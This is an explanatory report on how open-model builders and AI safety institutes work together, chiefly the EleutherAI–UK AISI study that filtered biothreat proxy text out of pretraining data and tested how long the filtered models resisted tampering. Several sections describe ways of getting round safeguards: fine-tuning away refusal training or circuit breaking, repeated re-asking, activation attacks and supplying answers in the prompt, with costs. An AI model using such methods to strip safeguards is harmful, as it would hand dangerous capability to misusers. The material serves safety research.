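# Technical collaborations between open-model builders and AI safety institutes

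## Open-model builders, AI safety institutes and what divides them

Open-model builders train artificial intelligence models and publish them for anyone to download. They range from small non-profit research groups to large Chinese companies. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The two sides have often disagreed about whether publishing a powerful model is wise, since nobody can recall it once others have downloaded it. Since 2025 they have also worked on some of the same technical problems, chiefly how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a downloadable model and how to measure what such a model can do.

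### What a builder releases

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer combines them with the words of a prompt, through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, to predict the next piece of text. The weights get most of their content during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a program runs a huge body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve its predictions. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights. Seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fill a file of about 14 gigabytes, and anyone who has that file and the code to run it has a working copy of the model.

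Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, which means the company keeps the weights (the model's learned parameters) private and customers send in text and get text back. DeepSeek V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its weights, but its Chinese maker does not publish the text it was trained on. Fully open models, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, also come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can examine and alter a model's behaviour with the weights alone. If they also have the training data, they can investigate where the behaviour came from, or remove some of the data, retrain the model and see what changes.

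Ai2 and EleutherAI are both non-profits. EleutherAI is a research group that volunteers started in 2020, and it has published several families of models along with their training data. Hugging Face is a company whose website is where builders usually post weights and others download them, so it matters here more as a host than as a builder. The other three builders are Chinese companies: DeepSeek; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. They release weights but not training data, and their models are far larger and more capable than EleutherAI's. The institutes therefore worry about different builders from the ones they work with. UK officials have done joint research with EleutherAI, while the models that British and American officials test for danger have mostly come from China.

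### The two institutes and their changing names

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the subjects the institute would cover, and ruled out bias and freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treated the change as a clear break with the original mandate. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security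 all along. Ten days after announcing the new name, Kyle promised in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), published by the UK Parliament, that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

The American body, now on its third name, began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI that kept safety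 testing in place. CAISI's remit covered cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. The centre was also to evaluate "adversary" AI systems, check them for backdoors and foreign influence, and guard American technology against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

By mid-October 2026, CAISI had taken its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order of 29 September had made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST published its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as CAISI's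 work, and CAISI remains the more convenient name for the body that did them.

The centre's circumstances have changed more than its duties. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. A month later *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and, according to two former officials, had been told to report informally to a White House office. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The same story reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems to be true of its reports on how particular models perform, whose disappearance Congress began asking about in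 August, but guidance still comes out. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, advises on what to do when AI agents exceed their instructions.

### The argument over release

In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about its joint project with UK AISI, EleutherAI argues for open weights because they widen access, protect privacy, and let researchers study models directly. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, for example, never has to send patients' notes to a vendor. It also gets a model that no vendor can alter or switch off. Scientists value that stability because an experiment on a closed model may be impossible to repeat once the company updates it. Some experiments can't be run on a closed model at all, because a text interface gives no view of the model's internal workings.

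An argument about power lies behind this. If a handful of companies hold all the capable models, they decide who may use them, on what terms, and what the public gets to know about them. EleutherAI applies this argument to its own subject, the choice of pretraining text. It says private companies have the computers and expertise to study the subject, but competition and the risk of copyright suits give them good reason to keep the details private. Few academic or non-profit groups have had the money. EleutherAI says this is why there was no proper public answer for so long to the rather simple question of whether leaving dangerous material out of the training text makes a model safer. Open builders can therefore claim to produce safety knowledge that closed companies have reason to withhold.

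UK AISI concedes most of this. Its paper *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credited them with widening scrutiny and reducing market concentration. UK AISI's objection is that releasing the weights limits what a developer can do if the model later proves dangerous. If a company learns a month after launch that its closed model is good at breaking into networks, it can withdraw the model, tighten its safeguards or cut off customers who abuse it. A builder who has published the weights can slow the spread by stopping further downloads, and can offer a safer replacement in the hope that people switch. But the copies already made stay in use on private machines, where nobody can monitor them.

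The institute's best point is that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, while one who publishes cannot reverse the decision. That option is more valuable when less is known about what a new model can do. But the argument is weaker for less dangerous models, and it barely applies to small research models like those EleutherAI trains. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies its warning of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" to models with dangerous capabilities.

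CAISI's concern is partly about where a model comes from. Its remit singles out adversaries' systems, and it would also worry about a hidden backdoor or political slant in a closed Chinese model. Because so many leading open-weight models are Chinese, this concern is easily confused with concern about open weights, and it helps to separate the two when reading American evaluations.

Much of the disagreement over openness is about facts. One question is how much a given release adds to what malicious users can already get. EleutherAI notes that users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, which suggests that the safeguards on closed models are fragile too. An open release should then be compared with a closed model whose safeguards can be bypassed. An institute would reply that a company can fix weaknesses in its own service. Another question is timing. As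 long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models get some warning of what will soon be freely available. UK AISI measures that lag in months. A builder can fairly answer that withholding models also does harm, because some research never gets done and people depend on a few suppliers, and that these harms are harder to count than cyberattacks.

### Why added safeguards come off

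On a closed service, the company applies several safeguards that the user can't control. An input filter, a program separate from the model, scans each prompt on the company's servers and blocks it if it appears to ask for something like a nerve agent recipe. If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse, because the company has given it refusal training, which is extra training on examples where the right response to a harmful request is to say no. Another filter can check the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also keep records and close the account of someone who repeatedly makes the same prohibited request.

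Now suppose that the user has the weights. The input filter is a separate piece of software, so the user simply runs the model without it. Monitoring ends as well, since the prompts never leave the user's computer. Refusal training holds out slightly longer, because it is in the weights themselves. But the user can change the weights by the same method the company used to set them. Each step of training applies a rule of this form:

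θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that raises L fastest, and η is the step size. The company chose an L that is low when the model refuses harmful requests. The user pairs some harmful requests with helpful answers, so that L is low when the model complies, and runs the same rule. This is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and people do it every day for innocent purposes.

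Even safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples, according to UK AISI. This can also happen unintentionally. EleutherAI found that safeguards added after training can break down when someone fine-tunes a model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Refusal training mostly changes when a model will answer, not what it knows, so fine-tuning only has to restore access to the chemistry or biology the model learned in pretraining. Some safeguards can be bypassed without fine-tuning. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got their answers by asking again a few times.

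The builders and the institutes agree on this diagnosis. EleutherAI criticizes the field for adapting techniques made for closed services to open-weight models. In their best-guess ratings of the available methods, UK AISI's safeguards researchers placed two near the top, controlling what goes into the training data and audits in which testers with full access to the weights try to elicit the model's worst behavior. The filtering project, which removed dangerous material from the training text before training, built on this shared view.

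### Four kinds of contact

In joint research, people from a builder and an institute plan experiments together and publish them under both names. The filtering project, which also involved the University of Oxford, is the clearest example. Joint research requires the most from both sides, but neither has to adopt the other's politics. EleutherAI opened its post about the project with a disclaimer that the views in it were not necessarily those of its partners.

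An institute can also use an open model as a testbed for experiments rather than as a product. Some of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, requires access to weights. The institute only has to download the model, and the builder may never hear of the work. The institute still depends on builders, because without public weights it would have to ask a company's permission or train its own models.

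Shared software and research agendas are even looser forms of collaboration. One side publishes a testing tool or a list of unsolved problems, and the other uses it, adds to it or ignores it. Formal agreements do not always involve an open-model builder. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a 600-question chemistry test that came out of the American centre's research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. NIST has announced a similar agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit known for privacy software.

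Government testing is the most common form and the easiest to mistake for partnership. An institute needs the owner's consent to examine the inside of a closed model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so officials can test it, fine-tune it and publish the results whether the builder helps, objects or says nothing. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July the UK and US governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). An institute cannot recall an open model, but it has better access to it than to most closed models. A published test provides evidence about the model, but it is evidence of collaboration only if the builder took part.

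## How EleutherAI and the UK institute filtered the training data

### Who did the work

In August 2025 ten researchers published *Deep Ignorance*, a study of whether a developer can prevent a language model from learning about biological weapons by deleting the relevant text before training. If a model never learned the subject, removing its refusals gives an attacker little help. Stephen Casper of UK AISI, one of the two lead authors, described the aim in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) as models that are "not only safe off the shelf, but also resist harmful tampering".

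Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Her colleague Kyle O'Brien, the other lead author, ran the pretraining and the filtering, and repaired the test that the team used to measure the results. Casper set up the existing safeguards for comparison and then attacked the finished models. He had not trained those models himself, although he and O'Brien both had a stake in the paper. Seven of the ten authors list UK AISI as an affiliation and three list EleutherAI. Yarin Gal and Xander Davies list both Oxford and the institute.

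O'Brien developed the filters on graphics processors (GPUs) that CoreWeave, a cloud company, had donated to EleutherAI. The pretraining runs were done under a separate $476,000 contract. Casper ran his tampering tests on Isambard, a British computing cluster that the GW4 group of universities and the Met Office maintain. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the study is "one of only a handful" from outside the leading companies to train language models from scratch. After peer review, EleutherAI and its partners published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

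### Choosing what to remove

To decide what to filter out, the team used an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* explains that the questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge because they ask about harmless facts that a person with dangerous expertise would tend to know. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions and comes with two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Experts chose 24,453 papers for the collection containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 for the one on general biology.

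The team worked with a proxy whose questions and papers are not dangerous in themselves, so EleutherAI could publish its models, code and most of its data. It held back only the documents that the filters had removed.

The choice also made the task easier than it would be in practice. WMDP-Bio draws its questions from some of the same papers the team used to build the filter, so the filter closely matched the exam. A company worried about some other subject would first have to find experts to label thousands of examples.

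### The filter, step by step

The first stage is a word search. The team gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The team then used the same model to check whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the team kept only those for which proxy papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. This left 6,178 terms. Some are narrow, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), and others are broad, such as "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics".

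A program then checks every training document against the list. The search runs on ordinary processors and costs almost nothing. Documents with fewer than two listed terms go straight into the training set. Of the 410 million pretraining documents, 91.58% did so, and the other 8.42%, about 34.5 million, contained two or more listed terms.

In a test on papers the team had held back, the list flagged 98% of those with proxy knowledge. It also flagged many harmless papers, so only 58% of flagged papers belonged to the target group. That share fell to 44% when the team added web pages to the test.

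The second stage keeps harmless documents from being removed. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small model that classifies text, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 documents labelled as proxy knowledge or not. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but relevant facts on the web might also appear in lectures or exams. So the team had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures and exams, and had another Llama model label about 75,000 web pages.

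The finished classifier processes a flagged document in chunks and estimates the probability that each one contains proxy knowledge. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, or just over 1%, the whole document is removed. The team set the threshold this low because it preferred losing harmless text to keeping text that contained proxy knowledge.

The two main versions of the filter, Strong and Weak, differ only in annealing, a short later stage of training on selected, higher-quality text. In pretraining, both use the word search alone and delete every document it flags, 8.42% of the total. In annealing, the Strong Filter does the same and deletes 9.36% of the documents, while the Weak Filter has the classifier review the flagged documents and deletes 4.96%. The names are slightly misleading, because pretraining supplies ten elevenths of the text, so most of the data is strictly filtered under either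 version.

The process removed some irrelevant documents, contrary to the University of Oxford's claim in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* that it removed "only the relevant materials". The team's samples of annealing documents deleted by the Weak Filter include an encyclopaedia entry on a 2020 college basketball tournament, a news item about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from copying. At least the first two deletions have an obvious cause. The team had told the labelling model to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID, and the tournament was cancelled because of COVID-19, while the oil story was about the Omicron variant. Most of the deleted documents, though, were scientific papers, including ordinary medical research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease.

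### Matched models

To test the filter, the team trained a new model for each version of it, because a developer cannot remove text from a model that has already learned from it. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. The team trained each one on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens from a cleaned-up collection of English web pages. Annealing then used the other 50 billion, half from more web pages and half from scientific papers, Wikipedia, and questions with answers. One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors.

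The unfiltered model is the most important in the set because it lets researchers isolate the effect of filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, it has the same design, settings and number of training tokens as the filtered models. Only the training documents differ, so any large gap in scores must come from them. Without such a baseline, if a company's filtered model does worse than its rivals' models on questions about viruses, an outsider cannot tell whether filtering is the reason, because the rivals may have used different text, a bigger model or a longer training run. UK AISI noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering, but the details of their methods were not public.

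The match is not quite exact. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the filtered models had to train on some documents twice to reach 550 billion tokens. In annealing, the Weak Filter also replaced removed documents with ones that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the data normal. Neither adjustment seems likely to explain much of the difference in the models' results.

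The baseline also had to know enough for a loss of knowledge to be measurable. The team put more scientific text into annealing than Ai2 had used for OLMo 2, whose recipe it otherwise followed, and trained only until the baseline passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The baseline reached 52.8%, lower than similar-sized open models such as OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (72.4%). The team chose to spend its money on more versions of the filter instead of on one better model. It also skipped the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The models are meant for experiments and would make poor assistants, since they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves.

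### What filtering cost

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the rule gives 2.26 × 10²² operations. The team measured a multiplier of 8.32 rather than 6, mainly because its software saved memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results, so the actual total was 3.14 × 10²².

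Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the training text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 0.83% of the training total, or about 1.2% if that total is estimated with the rule of thumb. About half of those operations went to generating the rewritten papers. The Weak Filter used less, 0.61%, because its classifier processed only annealing documents.

The filter's share of compute should fall for a bigger model. Around 70% of the filter's compute went to preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer does once. The rest grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model, whereas the compute for training the model grows with both. For a model ten times larger, trained on the same text, the share would fall to about 0.08%. These figures leave out the experts' work in choosing the labelled papers, which the makers of WMDP had already paid for.

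### Repairing the test

Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers, so blind guessing should score 25%. The team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Question writers often add detail to the right answer to make it strictly true, which makes it longer than the others. In one question about what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, the right answer is a long, precise description, while the wrong ones are short and general. A model that had learned no virology could therefore score well above chance, which would make a filter that had worked perfectly look like a failure.

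To find the questions with this flaw, the team gave three open models the answer choices without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 items, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The team removed those 405 and kept the other 868. It included Llama 3.3 because that model's training text ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

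The second repair was a different kind of test. In the cloze version, the model never sees the four options side by side. Instead a program computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question:

score(a) = (1/|a|) × Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, aₜ is the answer's t-th token, and |a| is the answer's length. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options, and kept 1,076. EleutherAI released both repaired tests, so others who use WMDP-Bio can adopt them.

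The filtered models might also have scored poorly because the filter had removed so many quizzes that the models were bad at multiple choice. To check, the team fine-tuned the baseline and the Weak Filter model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the repaired questions, to 45.6% and 35.8% respectively. The gap between them stayed at about ten points, which suggests that the filtered model scored lower because it knew less.

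### The rival safeguard

Casper compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier research had found to be the most tamper-resistant of the methods that developers apply after training. It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from the text and passes to the next. The team's models have 32 layers. Circuit breaking adds small sets of new weights at six of them and trains those weights on two kinds of text, harmless and harmful. In outline, it tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

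‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ + max(0, cos(h′(z), h(z)))

Here h is the original model's activations and h′ the altered model's, x is a harmless text and z a harmful one. The first term is small when the altered model processes harmless text as the original did. In the second, cos measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles. When it reaches 0, the altered model's activations as it processes text about, say, enhancing a virus no longer resemble the original ones, and the later layers get a scrambled signal. The model still learned the biology in pretraining, but it can't use it while the added weights are active.

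The team also tested a stronger form that adds latent adversarial training. At each training step, a program looks for small changes to the model's activations that would draw out the unwanted knowledge, and the model learns to withstand them.

### Scores before tampering

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline model, lists scores for the whole set, and the table shows the main ones. The general score averages four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

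| Model | WMDP-Bio, repaired multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | – |
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak Filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong Filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Baseline with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

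EleutherAI described the filtered models' performance as close to random chance. This is accurate for the cloze test, where the Strong Filter model scored no better than chance, but it overstates the filter's effect on multiple choice. There the baseline scored 18 points above chance and the Weak Filter model 9, so the filtered model kept half of the baseline's advantage. Some of that may come from remaining test-taking tricks, since the repair removed only the questions that all three models could guess. Some may also come from biology text that got past the filter, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

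The Strong Filter's slightly worse result on multiple choice is probably due to chance. With 868 questions, a score typically varies by about 1.6 points either way, and the two filters' scores differ by only 1.4 points.

Removing less text seems to leave the model with more proxy knowledge. The team trained another model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, so that the filter removed only documents rated more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. That filter deleted 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, and the resulting model scored 38.0% on multiple choice and 29.4% on cloze. A more accurate classifier might achieve the effect of stricter filtering with fewer deletions.

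Filtering harmed general ability so little that EleutherAI was surprised, and it concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little data than too much. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, the baseline model scored 44.9%, the Weak Filter model 44.8%, and the Strong Filter model 43.2%. The Weak Filter model has a higher average than the baseline in the table, but almost all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Scores on LAMBADA vary widely, so the gain is not evidence that filtering improves a model. The baseline's LAMBADA score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during annealing, without any filtering.

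The team checked school and college biology separately and found little damage, but it left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the material the filter was meant to remove. A filter that deletes hepatitis research would be most likely to do harm in those two fields, so medical users can't tell from this check how much useful knowledge was lost.

The team also tried to get correct answers from the models by changing only the prompt. One method put 16 sample questions with correct answers before the real one. The filtered models resisted this better than the baseline, but not as well as the models with circuit breaking. The other method searched automatically for a string of characters that would make correct answers more likely when placed before any question. Filtering did better on average against this method.

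Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training matched or beat both filters on both biology tests, with little loss of general ability. A developer can also add it to an existing model, while filtering requires retraining from the raw text, so these results don't make filtering the obvious choice. The two methods can be combined, and adding plain circuit breaking to the Weak Filter model cut its multiple-choice score to 25.5%, about what random guessing would get. Filtering's advantage for an open-model builder was its durability when other people modified the weights.

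## How the filtered models held up against tampering

Casper attacked the finished models in three ways. He fine-tuned them on the kind of text the filter had removed, fine-tuned them on harmless text, and altered their activations while they answered questions. After each attack, he reran the repaired WMDP-Bio tests and compared the results with those of the unfiltered baseline.

### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

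The main attack used WMDP's papers on proxy knowledge, which was like giving the models the textbook before the exam. Each run went through the papers twice, a total of 305 million tokens, and updated the weights after every 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens per step

305,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 9,300 steps

EleutherAI rounds this up to 10,000. The run is long for fine-tuning but uses only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, which used 550 billion. Casper averaged the results of four runs, two that adjusted every weight and two that trained only a small set of added weights.

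Fine-tuning raised every model's score. The baseline with circuit breaking started with a lower multiple-choice score than either filtered model, but a small amount of fine-tuning brought it back to the plain baseline's level. The filtered models were still below the baseline at the end of the run. EleutherAI calls them "noticeably worse" and shows the gap on graphs, but doesn't give exact final scores. Circuit breaking probably held up less well because fine-tuning only has to undo the scrambling it adds, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts from the papers.

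EleutherAI says that filtering outperforms earlier safeguards "by over an order of magnitude". This compares how much fine-tuning the safeguards can take, not how safe the models are or how much they know. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often within a few dozen, whereas the filtered models were still below the baseline after more than 9,000. Steps are a rough unit, though, because some contain much more text than others. Earlier attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues ran for up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples in each, and those by Qi and colleagues for up to 1,000 steps with up to 64. Both come to at most 64,000 examples. Casper's attack used 10,000 steps of 16 examples, or 160,000 in total, which made it about two and a half times the size of the largest earlier ones.

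EleutherAI chose the word "resistance" over "robustness" because it hopes filtering will be enough against people who have little data, but doesn't expect it to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Its standard for success was also fairly modest, since a filtered model passed if its score stayed below the baseline's, even if the score had risen.

### Harmless text and altered activations

Casper also tried a weaker attack that doesn't rely on biology text, repeating the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the proxy papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

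The activation attack searched for small changes to a model's activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the test. The filtered models held up best on the cloze test. On multiple choice, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better than filtering, as expected, since that training exposes a model to this kind of change. EleutherAI suspects that the attack brought out general tricks for choosing among four options, because it was much less effective on the cloze test.

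Models with both filtering and circuit breaking withstood this attack better than models with only one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave little or no extra protection against fine-tuning.

### An outside test of the Strong Filter

EleutherAI released the models partly so that other people could try to break them. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked the Strong Filter model in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and got a much less favourable result. They trained it on WMDP-Bio itself, holding back part of the benchmark for testing. With the largest step size they tried, the model's score rose from 40.8% to over 60% after about 126 steps. The unfiltered baseline, before any tampering, scores 52.8% on the full benchmark. With a smaller step size, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, so the result depends heavily on how the attacker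 sets up the training.

Some of the gain may have come from learning how WMDP's writers phrase a right answer. By EleutherAI's count, the Strong Filter model scored 49.1% on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and 34.7% on the other 868. Suppose the training had taught it to get all 405 right and had taught it no biology. Its overall score would then be:

(405 + 0.347 × 868) ÷ 1,273 ≈ 55%

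The model did better than that. If the held-back part had a similar mix of questions, the model must also have improved on the harder ones, by learning either some biology or subtler tricks.

Rosati and colleagues ran the same attack on safeguards that developers add after training. With the largest step size, all of them failed after 20 to 66 steps, with circuit breaking failing after 23. Filtering lasted roughly two to six times as long, well short of an order of magnitude. This comparison may overstate filtering's advantage, because the other safeguards were applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a more knowledgeable model that passed 60% after only 10 steps without any safeguard.

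### Whether data is the attacker's bottleneck

The computing for such an attack costs very little. Casper's four runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one full run at about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. EleutherAI accepts that someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand for little more money. But it argues that good data will be the bottleneck, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. It suggests that a comparable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert time.

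The $200,000 is only a rough guide to the cost of the data. Dividing it by the 24,453 proxy papers gives about $8 a paper, but the money also paid for thousands of test questions and for work on chemistry and cybersecurity. Even so, if EleutherAI's estimate is right, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

The barrier may be lower than this. The biology papers came from PubMed, so the experts' contribution was selecting them. A collection also has to be made only once, and WMDP's is already available to researchers who register for it. But WMDP is a harmless proxy, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. EleutherAI says nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does to a safeguard.

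Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the filtered-out data is mostly public. They trained protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein's sequence, with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the omitted proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing. They concluded that filtering is not a strong safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the missing data. Seven of the twelve authors work at UK AISI, so the institute has helped to document the weakness of a method it also helped to develop.

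That result is consistent with EleutherAI's argument, since a lack of data didn't limit the attacker here. It also means a filter's value depends on how hard the removed material is to find, which a model's builder can't control.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. To measure how much this matters, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts in the proxy papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question, and the filtered models scored close to chance. In the open-book version, the models also saw the abstract, which contained the answer, and the filtered models scored nearly as well as the baseline.

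Circuit breaking worked better in the open-book test, because it interferes with how a model processes a subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. Someone with the weights can fine-tune a model and also give it the information, and every defence failed when Casper combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

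EleutherAI replies that an attacker who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This is persuasive when the answer is in a paper's abstract, but weaker when a beginner needs help understanding a paper or applying it to a new problem. The open-book test didn't measure that kind of help. EleutherAI also sees a use for the weakness on closed services, where a company could filter its model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted customers.

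### False documents and active suppression

The team also tried teaching the models false information. An earlier Anthropic experiment had shown that training on invented documents could change what a model treats as true. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers in two ways and mixed the results into the annealing data. The milder versions contained errors that a non-expert would probably miss. The stronger versions replaced the science with muddled school biology, and the example in Claude's instructions called the anthrax bacterium a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

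Training the models on false biology documents didn't work. The documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test, but on other tests they made no difference or raised the models' scores. EleutherAI suspects that even nonsense about biology made the models more familiar with its vocabulary, which helped them guess. It also notes that Claude had rewritten each paper separately, so the errors didn't add up to a consistent false account that a model could learn.

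A different use of the removed text has given better results. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on filtered data, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, with the sign of the usual rule reversed:

θ ← θ + cη∇L

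The extra step increases L, the model's error in predicting the medical text, and c sets the strength of that step. With this step added, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to make the largest model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. General performance hardly changed, but the model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

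### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering may work for only some kinds of unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Maini et al. and Li et al. removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and each found that after safety training the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it, which seems to contradict the biology results.

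EleutherAI explains the difference by separating knowledge from propensities. A fact about how a virus replicates is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A propensity is a tendency to behave a certain way, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. It requires no special information, because any model that has learned ordinary English has the words it needs for an insult.

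The team tested this on two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the other. The filtered model was also much easier to manipulate with sample exchanges in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which had done badly in the biology tests, was effective here. This supports the hypothesis, though a single pair of small models is weak evidence for a general rule.

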